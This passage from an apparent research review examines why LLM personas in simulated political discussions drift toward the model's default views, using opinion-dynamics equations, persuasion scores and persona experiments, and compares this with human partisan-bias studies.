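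$$z_i(t+1) - z_i(t) = \lambda_{\text{neigh}}\big(\bar z_i(t) - z_i(t)\big) + \lambda_0\big(z_i(0) - z_i(t)\big) + \lambda_b\big(b - z_i(t)\big),$$

where $\bar z_i(t)$ is the neighbours' average. The last part is the pull towards the default, with $\lambda_b$ as the fraction of the distance the agent covers in one step. General malleability would appear as a larger $\lambda_{\text{neigh}}$ for opposed personas.

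### Fitting the equation to simulated discussions

Probine and colleagues ran discussions among 30 agents on climate change, vaccines and gun control, using small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 (4 to 8 billion parameters). Each agent received one of five stances, from complete opposition to strong belief. Before every post, the prompt repeated this stance and included up to ten posts by the agent's neighbours. The researchers converted the posts into opinion scores, fitted the equations to 24 discussions for each model and topic, and tested them on eight others.

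The equations predicted the group's average opinion poorly without a bias term. Adding one reduced the error by 81–88% for Llama 3.1 and 56–66% for Qwen3. For Gemma 3, the reduction was about 85% on vaccines but only 24% on gun control and 14% on climate change, where the fit to the full spread of opinions became slightly worse. Including attachment to the starting opinion hardly helped, and its weight never exceeded 0.04. Letting agents give more weight to like-minded neighbours did not help much either.

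The fitted values for gun control show how much the models differ. The last row is calculated from the others:

| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on own current opinion ($\lambda_{\text{self}}$) | 0.6686 | 0.6798 | 0.6621 |
| Weight on neighbours ($\lambda_{\text{neigh}}$) | 0.0041 | 0.0512 | 0.1647 |
| Weight on starting opinion ($\lambda_0$) | 0.0383 | 0 | 0.0017 |
| Weight on the bias ($\lambda_b$) | 0.2891 | 0.2690 | 0.1715 |
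| Opinion that pulls on every agent ($b$) | 0.8513 | 0.6363 | 0.4019 |
| Long-run change in an agent if all its neighbours move from 0 to −1 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.49 |

The large weight on an agent's current opinion mostly reflects how finely the researchers divided time and their choice to carry an agent's previous score forward when it had not posted during a step, so it doesn't mean that agents are stubborn. The weight affects how fast an agent's opinion changes, while the balance between the other weights determines where that opinion settles.

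### How the bias produces an asymmetry

Take two Llama 3.1 agents that discuss gun control, one starting at −1 and the other at +1. Because $b$ is 0.8513, the first is opposed and the second is aligned. If we hold all their neighbours at 0, their opinions after one step are

$$0.6686(-1) + 0.0041(0) + 0.0383(-1) + 0.2891(0.8513) \approx -0.46$$

$$0.6686(1) + 0.0041(0) + 0.0383(1) + 0.2891(0.8513) \approx 0.95$$

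The opposed agent moves 0.54 points and the aligned agent only 0.05. By the third step, the opposed agent has crossed the midpoint and stands at 0.14. To find where each agent finally settles, we look for an opinion $z^*$ that the equation leaves unchanged:

$$z^* = \frac{\lambda_{\text{neigh}}\,\bar z + \lambda_0 z(0) + \lambda_b b}{1 - \lambda_{\text{self}}}$$

This gives about 0.63 for the opposed agent and 0.86 for the aligned one, so they move 1.63 and 0.14 points in total. The neighbours had almost no influence. Even if they had all strongly shared the opposed agent's view, that agent would have settled only 0.01 points lower. Yet anyone who compared only the agents' first and last opinions would conclude that the opposed agent was far easier to persuade.

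Opposed agents may also be more responsive to arguments, but these results can't show it because Probine and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all the agents in a discussion. Testing this would require estimating $\lambda_{\text{neigh}}$ separately for opposed and aligned agents. Gemma 3 would suit that test better than Llama 3.1, since its agents responded to their neighbours on this topic.

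### What else the bias term could absorb

Probine and colleagues warn against treating $b$ as a direct measure of the model's opinion. It may also reflect the prompt, the language people typically use about a topic, and the method for scoring posts.

The researchers' scoring method measures how similar a post is to a statement and to its denial, then subtracts one similarity from the other. When they checked the scores against their own ratings of 100 Llama posts on climate change, the method identified strong agreement well but was noisier for sceptical posts. If sceptical posts often score too close to the middle, a sceptical agent will appear to drift even if it never changes its position. The researchers also scored the starting opinion from the stance in the prompt, not from a post, so any difference in how the method scores prompts and posts would look like movement in the first step.

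Errors of this kind can be large. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. One call to the model turned the speaker's number into a comment, and another turned the comment back into a number. A fixed formula used that number to update the listeners' beliefs. The policy question was fictional, so the models should have had no strong bias on it.

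Twenty easily influenced agents started with an average belief of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they simply averaged their beliefs, they would reach a consensus near that value, and with GPT-5.4 they did agree on 0.50. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 they agreed on 0.15, and with Llama 4 Scout on 0.01, because small errors in writing or reading the comments had accumulated in one direction over 20 rounds. A bias term fitted to these discussions would probably look like a firm opinion, even though the policy under discussion doesn't exist.

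If the pull comes from the model's views, it should disappear on a neutral topic, where the model has none. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents discussed what kind of person "Noah" is. Opinion-dynamics models without a bias term described most of the discussions fairly well, but fitted Mistral Large's poorly. The average weight on the agents' starting opinions was again low, between 0.02 and 0.18.

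This is consistent with a pull that depends on the topic, but the design could have hidden a pull. The agents' assigned stances ran evenly from strongly negative to strongly positive, so their average was neutral. The agents would have moved to the middle whether they were averaging each other's views or being pulled towards a neutral default.

### Separating a view from a habit of agreeing

All nine values of $b$ that Probine and colleagues estimated are positive, so the agents always drifted towards agreeing with the statement. A default view could cause this, but so could a general habit of agreeing.

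Brockers and colleagues separated these explanations by measuring each agent's opinion on both a statement and its negation. An agent that thinks climate change is important should agree with one and disagree with the other, while an agent that tends to agree with any statement will rate both higher. Some models failed this test even without an assigned opinion. Mixtral agreed that humans possess free will and agreed equally that they do not. Grok 4.1 disagreed with both the statement that social media has a positive impact on society and its negation.

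Their equation for an agent's change of opinion $\Delta x_i$ in one round, on a scale from −2 to +2, has four parts:

$$\Delta x_i = \alpha(x_j - x_i) + \beta_{\text{topic}}(\pm b - x_i) + \beta_{\text{agree}}(2 - x_i) + \beta_{\text{anchor}}(x_1(0) - x_i)$$

- The first part is the influence of the other agent, whose opinion is $x_j$.
- The second is topic bias, a pull towards the default view $b$. Its sign reverses when the statement is negated.
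- The third is agreement bias, which pulls towards +2 for both versions of the statement.
- The fourth is anchoring bias, a pull on the second speaker towards the first speaker's opening opinion $x_1(0)$. This differs from the attachment to one's own starting opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

The full version also lets each influence fade over the discussion and includes random variation.

In all six models Brockers and colleagues tested, topic bias alone explained more of the changes than any other single influence. Agreement bias varied more across models. It was about as strong as topic bias in Llama 3.1 8B, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, and negative in Qwen2.5, whose agents tended to disagree. Anchoring was usually slightly negative and predicted very little.

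For GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, the other agent's influence was at least as strong as topic bias when the researchers estimated all the effects together. But these two models' agents also changed their opinions the least, so this result doesn't mean they were easy to persuade.

Topic bias usually pulled agents towards the answer the model gave without an assigned opinion, but there were large exceptions. When asked without a persona whether humans possess free will, Llama mildly agreed (0.86), but the estimated pull in its discussions was towards near-total disagreement (−1.99). The social effects of social media showed a similar gap (0.78 and −1.93). On these topics, a researcher who relied on a single question without a persona would label the wrong personas as opposed to the model's bias. The mismatch could also come from the equation, since several of its influences can produce similar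 movements.

### Testing for a hidden anchor

An equation with more adjustable parts nearly always fits past data better, so a stricter test is whether its estimates also predict a new discussion. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, applied this test to medical diagnosis. Three agents read the same symptoms, and each gave probabilities for the five diseases it considered most likely. In each of five more rounds, every agent saw its own previous answer and one other agent's, then revised its list.

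The probability of the correct disease sometimes rose above every agent's starting value. In one Llama discussion, the probability of COVID, the correct answer, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Pokharel and Dantu explain such cases with a hidden anchor, an internal belief that keeps pulling on an agent whatever its neighbours answer. The anchor works like the bias term, except that it can differ between agents.

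They ran every case three times, estimated the anchors from two runs and predicted the changes in the third. The table gives the share of variation that each equation predicted ($R^2$). A score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative score is worse:

| Model | Averaging only | With attachment to starting opinion | With hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
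| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

On the runs used for fitting, the hidden anchor gave the best result for all three models. On new runs, it clearly helped only with Llama. The evidence for Qwen3 is weak, since predictions with the anchor were best for seven of the ten diseases but not on average. For gpt-oss-20b, the anchor made predictions much worse.

Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result comes from one model, and that they inferred the anchors from answers without finding them inside the model. Confidence could also have risen without any hidden belief, if the agents treated a matching answer as independent evidence. For example, if a disease has a 0.5 probability beforehand and two doctors with independent evidence each put it at 0.6, combining their evidence gives about 0.69.

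The negative result for gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence about political personas. The medical agents had no personas, so their first answers were already close to the model's default, and a pull towards the default would hardly have moved them. A persona that starts far from the default could still drift towards it on the same model.

### Scoring how easily a persona moves

Discussions are a complicated place to look for these effects, because every agent's output changes the next agent's prompt. It is simpler to measure how much one piece of text changes one answer. In Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, the text before a question is a context that competes with what the model learned in training. Their persuasion score measures how far a context $c$ changes the probabilities of the possible answers $a$ to a question $q$:

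$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c,q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

The persuasion score is 0 if the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score averages the persuasion score over many contexts, so it describes the question rather than any single argument.

Du and colleagues tested the scores on factual questions about real and invented subjects, such as people and places. With a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of 122 types of open question and 61 of 122 types of yes–no question. The most susceptible subjects also tended to appear rarely near the relevant answer in the training data.

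We can extend the scores to personas, although Du and colleagues did not. If the context is a persona, the persuasion score measures how far the role moves the model from its default. If the persona is part of the question and the contexts are speeches, the susceptibility score measures how easily the speeches sway the persona. If familiarity has the same effect here, personas of obscure politicians should be more susceptible than those of famous ones, whatever their politics. A fair comparison would therefore match opposed and aligned politicians on familiarity.

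The score doesn't remove the threshold problem. In the earlier example, the two personas are equally responsive, but the far-right one has a persuasion score of 0.12 and the Socialist one 0.04, so the far-right persona looks three times as easy to persuade.

The score also has no direction. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, address this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures whether a context moves the answer towards or away from a chosen target. In its basic form, it is the change in the target's probability:

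$$\rho = p(\text{target} \mid c,q) - p(\text{target} \mid q)$$

Because the score uses probabilities, it can detect changes that leave the final answer the same. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models nine positive film reviews and one negative one, and varied the position of the negative review. The negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, but the ratings the models chose did not show this pattern. The order of speeches in a simulated debate could similarly shift a model's probabilities without changing its vote.

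If the target is the model's default vote, the sign of the score can distinguish the two versions of the hypothesis, general malleability and a pull towards the default. Suppose the default is FOR and an opposed persona reads a speech against the proposal. In the earlier numerical example, general malleability gives a score of −0.19 and a pull towards the default gives +0.17. The default vote has to come from the same model reading the same speech without a persona.

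## Do other persuasion tests find the same asymmetry?

Most persuasion tests on language models don't give the model a partisan persona, but they can show whether it responds more to some political arguments than to others. In one of the largest, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) gave political identities to the users but no persona to the model they argued with.

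### Arguing with a model that has no persona

The researchers took 5,376 debates about politics and economics from Debate.org, a website where two people argued over a proposition and readers voted for a winner. They turned each debater's posts into one side of a conversation with a language model, making small edits so that the posts addressed the model instead of the original opponent. They also ran nearly 150,000 conversations with simulated users, mostly about the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. They tested Llama 3 70B and three Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

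Each model first gave its view of the proposition, and the user then argued with it for up to five turns. Other language models labelled every reply for whether it agreed with the proposition and whether it challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the user's argument.

The researchers calculated three main outcomes from these labels, including adoption and conversion. Adoption means the model accepted or amplified the user's argument. Conversion means the model started on the opposite side of the proposition and ended on the user's side. Conversion is the better measure of persuasion because a model can adopt an argument when it already agreed with the user, or when it concedes a point but keeps its position.

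In the Debate.org conversations that lasted five turns, the models adopted the arguments of left-wing debaters 39.0% of the time, those of right-wing debaters 15.5% and those of radical-right debaters 3.3%. These figures are rough because only 362 conversations lasted that long. After adjusting for the model's starting position, the debater's apparent competence and other differences, the researchers estimated a left-right gap of 7.6 percentage points for adoption and about 4.8 for conversion.

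When a model saw both sides of a debate, it preferred the left-wing debater in 61% of the relevant comparisons, the right-wing debater in 33% and the radical-right debater in 25%. Readers had spread their votes much more evenly across the political groups, which suggests that the right-wing debaters had not simply argued worse. The model chose the readers' winner in only 57% of cases, barely more than chance.

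### Separating the speaker from the position

Real debaters choose what to defend, so a left-wing debater usually defends a left-wing position. To separate the debater's politics from the position, the researchers had simulated users of every political orientation argue both sides of each proposition. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the arguments, appealing to values typical of each user's orientation. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach.

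The table shows how often the models adopted the users' arguments by the last turn:

| User's orientation | Defending a progressive position | Defending a conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right | 45.9% | 10.8% |
| All five orientations | 68.4% | 26.7% |

The position a user defended mattered more than the user's own politics. Even a radical-right user defending a progressive position did better than a left-wing user defending a conservative one. With the position held fixed, the adjusted adoption rate was still 13.6 points higher for left-wing than for right-wing users, and the conversion rate was 9.4 points higher. The adoption gap was 36.5 points when users could choose their own positions, so much of the left-wing users' apparent advantage probably came from the positions they defended.

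The difference between 68.4% and 26.7% overstates how much better progressive arguments persuade. The models already leaned progressive, and a model that agrees with a position can accept an argument for it without changing its view. The 9.4-point gap in conversion avoids this problem because it counts only models that started on the other side, but it compares users rather than positions.

Users' writing style and persistence also affected how often the models adopted their positions. The adjusted adoption rate was 9.1 points higher for users who wrote like experts than for users who wrote one or two casual sentences. Appealing to emotion, reasoning step by step or asking rhetorical questions made much less difference. As users persisted from the first turn to the fifth, adoption rose from 40.3% to 68.4% for progressive positions and from 7.3% to 26.7% for conservative ones.

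### Training on different encyclopedias

The gap between left-wing and right-wing users could come from the models or from the messages the users wrote. To find out which, Elbouanani and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen models on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. They took the text from 52,304 articles that exist in both. Other researchers had found that Grokipedia leans to the right of Wikipedia.

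Qwen3-8B's adjusted adoption rate was 13.1 points higher for left-wing than for right-wing users after training on Wikipedia, but 1.2 points lower after training on Grokipedia. For Qwen3-32B, the gap shrank from 8.6 points with Wikipedia to 0.1 with Grokipedia. The reversal in the smaller model is slight, so it is safer to conclude that training on Grokipedia removed the left-wing advantage than that it created a right-wing one.

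The simulated users had the same profiles and instructions in both conditions. If the gap had come only from weaker right-wing messages, it should have remained when the training text changed. This finding matches the earlier result in which fine-tuning on a Republican agent's answers shifted all the simulated debaters towards the Republican view.

### How the argument's direction can make a persona look persuadable

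If a model gives more weight to arguments for its own side, an opposed persona could look easy to persuade even if playing the persona made no difference. Suppose an argument of strength $u$ changes a persona's score by

$$\Delta s = g\,m\,u,$$

where $g$ is again the persona's responsiveness and $m$ is the weight the model gives to arguments on that side. Let $m$ be 1.5 for arguments that point towards the model's default view and 0.5 for arguments that point away from it, and let $g$ be 1 for every persona.

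If each persona then hears an argument of strength 1 against its own position, the opposed persona moves 1.5 because the argument points towards the default, while the aligned persona moves only 0.5 because its argument points away from it. The opposed persona seems three times as easy to persuade, although both have the same responsiveness. To test for general malleability, researchers would have to give both personas the same arguments in both directions.

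This effect also differs from a pull towards the default, which moves a persona regardless of the argument. Such a pull could help explain why some of the smaller model's far-right personas switched to FOR, the usual default, in the European Parliament experiment. It doesn't explain the switches to AGAINST, because the hostile speeches mostly pointed away from the default.

Elbouanani and colleagues didn't give the tested models a persona, so we don't know whether a model playing a conservative would still prefer progressive arguments. If it plays the role well, it might prefer conservative arguments instead.

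### Partisan personas and persuasive messages

Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, told six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters to answer as a typical, a left-leaning or a right-leaning social media user. The models then rated how likely they were to endorse a message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely).

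The messages were 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Human annotators had marked half of them as using one of four persuasion techniques: slogans, name-calling, emotionally loaded language, or appeals to fear or prejudice. The average ratings were:

| Persona | Tweets without a technique | Tweets with a technique | News without a technique | News with a technique |
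|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.55 |

The right-leaning personas endorsed messages with persuasion techniques much more than the left-leaning ones did, especially in tweets. The gap in tweets doesn't show that right-leaning personas are more susceptible to the techniques, because they rated tweets the same with or without one. The gap appeared because the other personas gave tweets with a technique lower ratings. In news, the right-leaning personas' ratings were 0.16 points higher with a technique, a small difference on a five-point scale.

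Even that difference may come from what the messages said, because the researchers compared different messages rather than two versions of the same one. For the news passages, the right-leaning personas' ratings rose most on topics such as border security, immigration arrests and censorship on Facebook. These personas may simply have agreed with many of those passages.

Agreement less obviously explains the tweet ratings. Left- and right-leaning personas rated ordinary tweets about the war almost the same, so they didn't disagree much about the subject in general, though tweets with slogans and insults may take more one-sided positions. Antelmi and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned to associate political orientations with certain kinds of rhetoric. A model playing a right-leaning user would then endorse loaded language because it predicts that such users like it. That rating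 would reflect a stereotype and wouldn't show that the message had changed the persona's position.

The researchers state that they measured endorsement, not changes of view. Each persona rated each message only once, so there was no earlier position to compare the rating with. But the right-leaning personas responded very differently from the typical user to tweets that used a technique. If the models' default had strongly influenced these personas, we would expect their ratings to fall as well.

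### Do left-leaning or right-leaning models hold their positions better?

In *Testing Conviction*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) compared eight left-leaning models with four right-leaning ones. Right-leaning models are hard to find, so they made three of the four by fine-tuning Llama models on right-wing answers. Each model responded to the 19 economic statements of the Political Compass Test, first without arguments and then with supporting and opposing arguments written by DeepSeek-R1-32B.

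Without a persona, both left-leaning and right-leaning models more often kept positions that matched their overall leaning when they read the arguments, so right-wing positions are not always easier to change. The left-leaning models kept 57 of their 110 left-wing positions (52%) and 16 of their 42 right-wing ones (38%). The right-leaning models kept 34 of their 50 right-wing positions (68%) and 10 of their 26 left-wing ones (38%). These counts were calculated from the published percentages.

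The paper's headline figures use a looser standard, under which a model is consistent on a topic if it kept a position under argument in at least one condition and never kept opposite positions in different conditions. A model can therefore count as consistent even if arguments changed its answer in some conditions. When the researchers varied the persona, the left-leaning models were consistent on 58–95% of topics and the right-leaning models on 63–89%. The second range comes from the paper's results section and matches its detailed figures, but the introduction gives it as 68–89%. When the researchers varied the arguments instead, the ranges were 47–89% for the left-leaning models and 63–89% for the right-leaning models.

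These ranges overlap so much that a model's leaning poorly predicts how well it resists arguments. The topic mattered more than the leaning. Some models, whichever way they leaned overall, firmly defended a position on private healthcare but easily changed their answer on progressive taxation.

Uncertainty predicted some of these changes. Kabir and colleagues sampled ten answers to each statement, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they spread across the groups. For the model where this worked best, there was a 78% chance that a position that changed had a higher uncertainty score than one that held, compared with 50% for random guessing. This fits the threshold explanation.

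### A closer test of opposed personas

The same study contains something close to a direct test of the hypothesis, although Kabir and colleagues don't present it as one. They also told each model to answer as a left-leaning person and as a right-leaning person, and tested those answers against arguments too. From the average rates they published, we can calculate how often a position that fitted the role gave way:

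| Model and role | Topics where the model's own position had survived the arguments | Topics where it had given way |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning model, left-leaning role (aligned) | 17% | 73% |
| Left-leaning model, right-leaning role (opposed) | 84% | 36% |
| Right-leaning model, right-leaning role (aligned) | 24% | 27% |
| Right-leaning model, left-leaning role (opposed) | 74% | 59% |

The table covers only topics where the model's own position matched its overall leaning, so the labels "aligned" and "opposed" apply to each issue. It also leaves out the many cases in which the model didn't take the role's side to begin with. On topics where left-leaning models had kept their own left-wing position despite the arguments, they still gave left-wing answers 58% of the time when told to be right-leaning.

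In three of the four comparisons, the opposed persona was persuaded more often than the aligned one. For the right-leaning models, the opposed personas were left-wing, and they were persuaded more than the right-wing ones, so the result can't be due to right-wing roles being easier to persuade in general.

The exception was topics where arguments had moved left-leaning models to the right. On these topics, right-wing personas were firmer than left-wing ones, presumably because the same arguments supported the right-wing persona. This suggests that a persona's firmness depends on which way arguments move the model on a topic, as well as on whether the persona opposes the model's bias.

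The evidence is fairly thin. The rates are averages over eight models and four models, they vary widely between models, and all the models are small or old. The study also recorded only which side a model took, so an opposed persona could have changed sides because it started close to the threshold. The results support the claim that opposed personas change sides more often, but they don't show that these personas respond more to the same argument.

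### Models argue better for their own side

In many of these tests, a model also wrote the arguments. If models write better arguments for positions they already favour, an opposed persona will face stronger counterarguments than an aligned one. An earlier experiment found that models were more persuasive when they defended their own view, but the judge was another language model.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested this on people. In their study, 616 British participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers instructed the model to maintain in some conversations that feminism had not gone far enough and in others that it had gone too far, but they didn't tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking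 to the model.

Compared with the control group, participants moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model argued for that side and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for the other. When the model had no assigned side, participants moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which suggests that the model's default view was closer to that side.

The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the conversations, after checking that its labels agreed with human ones about 92% of the time. The model argued quite differently for the two sides:

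| What the model did | Arguing "not far enough" | Arguing "too far" |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced new evidence or examples | 98% of conversations | 88% |
| Addressed the stated reasons of users who disagreed with it | 82.7% | 24.5% |

It also hedged in 89% of the "too far" conversations, compared with 56–66% in the other two conditions, and changed the subject in 55%, compared with 21–27%. Participants still found the model about equally persuasive on both sides. When researchers ask people to check that two sets of arguments are equally convincing, those people may therefore not notice a difference that affects their opinions.

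The study covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Frantzi and colleagues also note that coherent, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer than opposing ones, regardless of the model's bias. In a persona test, if the arguments on one side are weaker for any reason, the personas that hear them will seem harder to persuade.

The problem applies to Kabir and colleagues' results, because DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote all the arguments, and to the European Parliament experiment, because Llama3-70B rewrote the speeches. It is less serious for Elbouanani and colleagues' results, because they found the same political order with arguments people had written for Debate.org, and the gap depended on the model's training text.

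In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used only human-written arguments, taken from both sides of 107 disputed questions on ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They tested nine models, some on only part of the set, with no arguments, arguments on only one side, three arguments against one, and equal numbers on both sides. Most models changed their answers on many questions, so models can respond to human-written political arguments. However, the study did not use personas.

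### Differences between models

The same arguments can affect models very differently. On Triedman and Shmatikov's measure of how readily arguments change a model's answers, Grok 3 scored 39.2% above the median. Without arguments, models gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 model-question pairs. A persona that opposes such a firm default is a different test from one that opposes an answer the model gives 60% of the time.

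Arguments sometimes moved a model away from the position they supported. When Llama 3.1 8B read only arguments against banning TikTok, its support for a ban rose by 12.2%. The same small model's far-right personas unexpectedly moved towards FOR in the European Parliament experiment. Unexpected shifts like these may not require a persona.

Some models don't give a default view to compare with. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of trials and on sanctuary cities in 68.9%. It declined far less often when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. For such a model, a balanced set of arguments without a persona would be a better baseline than the question alone.

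It's also hard to rank models by how persuadable they are, because the order depends on the test. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after debates about moral dilemmas and safety questions, compared with 24.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. But after reading long political texts, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position more often (18.4%) than GPT-5 did. A result from one model and one kind of text may therefore not hold for others.

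Whether a long text was conservative or progressive also seemed to matter. Geng and colleagues tested four models on four books or reports. The models generally changed more answers as they read more of the two conservative texts, while any changes from the two progressive texts usually came early. The sample is small, but short and long speeches could produce different asymmetries.

Models may also differ in how stable their personas are before anyone argues with them. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* measured how much models' answers to a moral questionnaire varied within a persona and between personas. Variation within a persona depended mostly on the model family, with Claude models the most stable and Grok models the least. Larger models' answers varied more between personas. An unstable persona may switch its vote even if the argument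 had no effect.

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compared models that played sceptical personas. Phi-3-mini's personas changed their views the most. The models best at persuading others, Phi-3 and Mistral, were also the easiest to persuade.

### Differences between personas

Personas can differ in firmness for reasons largely unrelated to left-right bias. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had personas debate 131 moral dilemmas about relationships, such as who was to blame in a family quarrel. Each persona combined six traits, including age, country, personality and political ideology. Pairs of personas that disagreed then argued for up to five turns.

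When two personas reached agreement, libertarian-left ones were especially likely to end with their original answer. This looks like a persona holding firm because it matches the model's own bias. However, authoritarian personas on both the left and the right reached agreement less often and took longer than libertarian ones, which complicates that reading.

The models' answers without a persona also cast doubt on bias as the explanation. GPT-4o without a persona blamed the storyteller less than any of its persona groups did. Of those groups, the libertarian-left personas blamed the storyteller least, so they were closest to the default. Llama 4 Maverick without a persona blamed the storyteller more than its personas did on average, so its authoritarian-right personas should be closer to the default. If personas closer to the default were harder to persuade, we would expect the two models'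 debate results to differ, but the researchers describe broadly the same results for both.

Even a persona with no political content can affect how well a model resists persuasion. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, gave agents identities such as "woman" or "Asian" and removed claims that explicitly mentioned gender or race. They wrote each agent's opening statement and the first arguments against it in advance, then changed only the identity. In the persuasion tests, the firmest and least firm identities differed by 4.3 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the identities were genders or races.

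This design would suit political personas well, because any difference in resistance must come from the label and not from a different starting statement or a better argument. The European Parliament personas are hard to compare because they differed in more than their politics.

Finally, a model may change its answer without any persuasion. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked three models for their stance on disputed claims, showed them persuasive or control text, and asked again after eight unrelated questions. The models were given personas that described only a manner of speaking, such as "polite, structured, and efficient". Without a persuasion tactic, Mistral Nemo 12B made lasting changes to between 14.3% and 46.4% of its stances, depending on the persona.

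With no persuasion tactic, 86.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's stances changed and stayed changed. All five tactics tested produced fewer lasting changes, from 65.8% with appeals to urgency to 80.6% with evidence. Someone who saw only the evidence trials would have concluded that the model was extremely easy to persuade.

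## Do people show the same asymmetry?

Vote switching in a simulation is an error only if the real people would not have switched. People can't be opposed to or aligned with a default view, as personas are, because they have none separate from their own politics. But we can check whether an argument persuades some of the groups that personas represent more than others. If a model leans left, the hypothesis implies that its simulated conservatives will be easier to persuade than its simulated progressives. If real conservatives are also easier to persuade than real progressives, some of the switching by simulated conservatives is accurate.

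### Partisan bias on the left and right

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments with 18,815 participants in total. In each experiment, people judged information that was nearly identical except for the side it favoured. In a well-known example from 1979, supporters and opponents of capital punishment rated invented studies on whether it deters murder. The experimenters kept the studies' methods the same and changed only the results. Both sides rated the research as better when it supported their view.

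Liberals and conservatives were almost equally biased. The average effect was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias). Within studies, the difference between the two groups averaged 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038.

Individual studies varied much more. In a study on health care, the effect was 0.106 for liberals and 0.449 for conservatives. In another on gun control, it was 0.270 for liberals and −0.248 for conservatives, who judged the information more favourably when it went against their side. So we can't predict from the similar averages how each side will react on a particular issue.

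Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, objected that the experimenters had chosen their topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between liberals and conservatives. Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that the topics included abortion, immigration, gun control and many other central disputes. Most of the experimenters had not set out to compare the two groups, so they had little reason to favour either result. The topics may still not be representative, and Ditto et al. doubt that anyone could define a representative sample of political issues.

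Baron and Jost also argued that judging new information in the light of earlier beliefs is rational. Bayes' theorem helps to show what the two sides disagree about. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is what a person believed beforehand, and the second is the strength of the evidence. A firm opponent of capital punishment can accept a good study in its favour and still end up opposed, because the first ratio was very low. Ditto et al. accept this, but they object when people judge the strength of evidence by what they already believe, because then good evidence could never correct a mistaken belief.

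The meta-analysis excluded experiments that measured only people's general attitudes after they had read the evidence. This exclusion makes it better evidence of bias but a less useful benchmark for vote switching, because it measures how people judge an argument and not how far the argument moves them. Someone can rate a study as poor and still shift a little towards its conclusion.

### Do partisans move in parallel?

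In a series of randomised experiments described in *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022), people on both sides moved slightly toward the information they received and rarely if ever moved the other way. Coppock argues that this is the usual pattern. In a 2021 draft of the book, he puts a typical effect at about five percentage points, of which a third to a half remains after ten days.

In one experiment, some participants read an opinion piece by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, and others read nothing. All of them then rated the policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). The table shows how much the article raised support, with standard errors in brackets:

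| Sample | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) |
| 518 policy professionals | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) |

Coppock treats these as parallel shifts because both parties moved in the same direction. But among the online workers, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, and the gap of 0.59 is more than twice its standard error (about 0.25). The estimate for Democratic professionals is also compatible with no movement. The experiment tested only one side of the argument, so we can't tell whether Republicans are more responsive in general or only to an article by a Republican senator.

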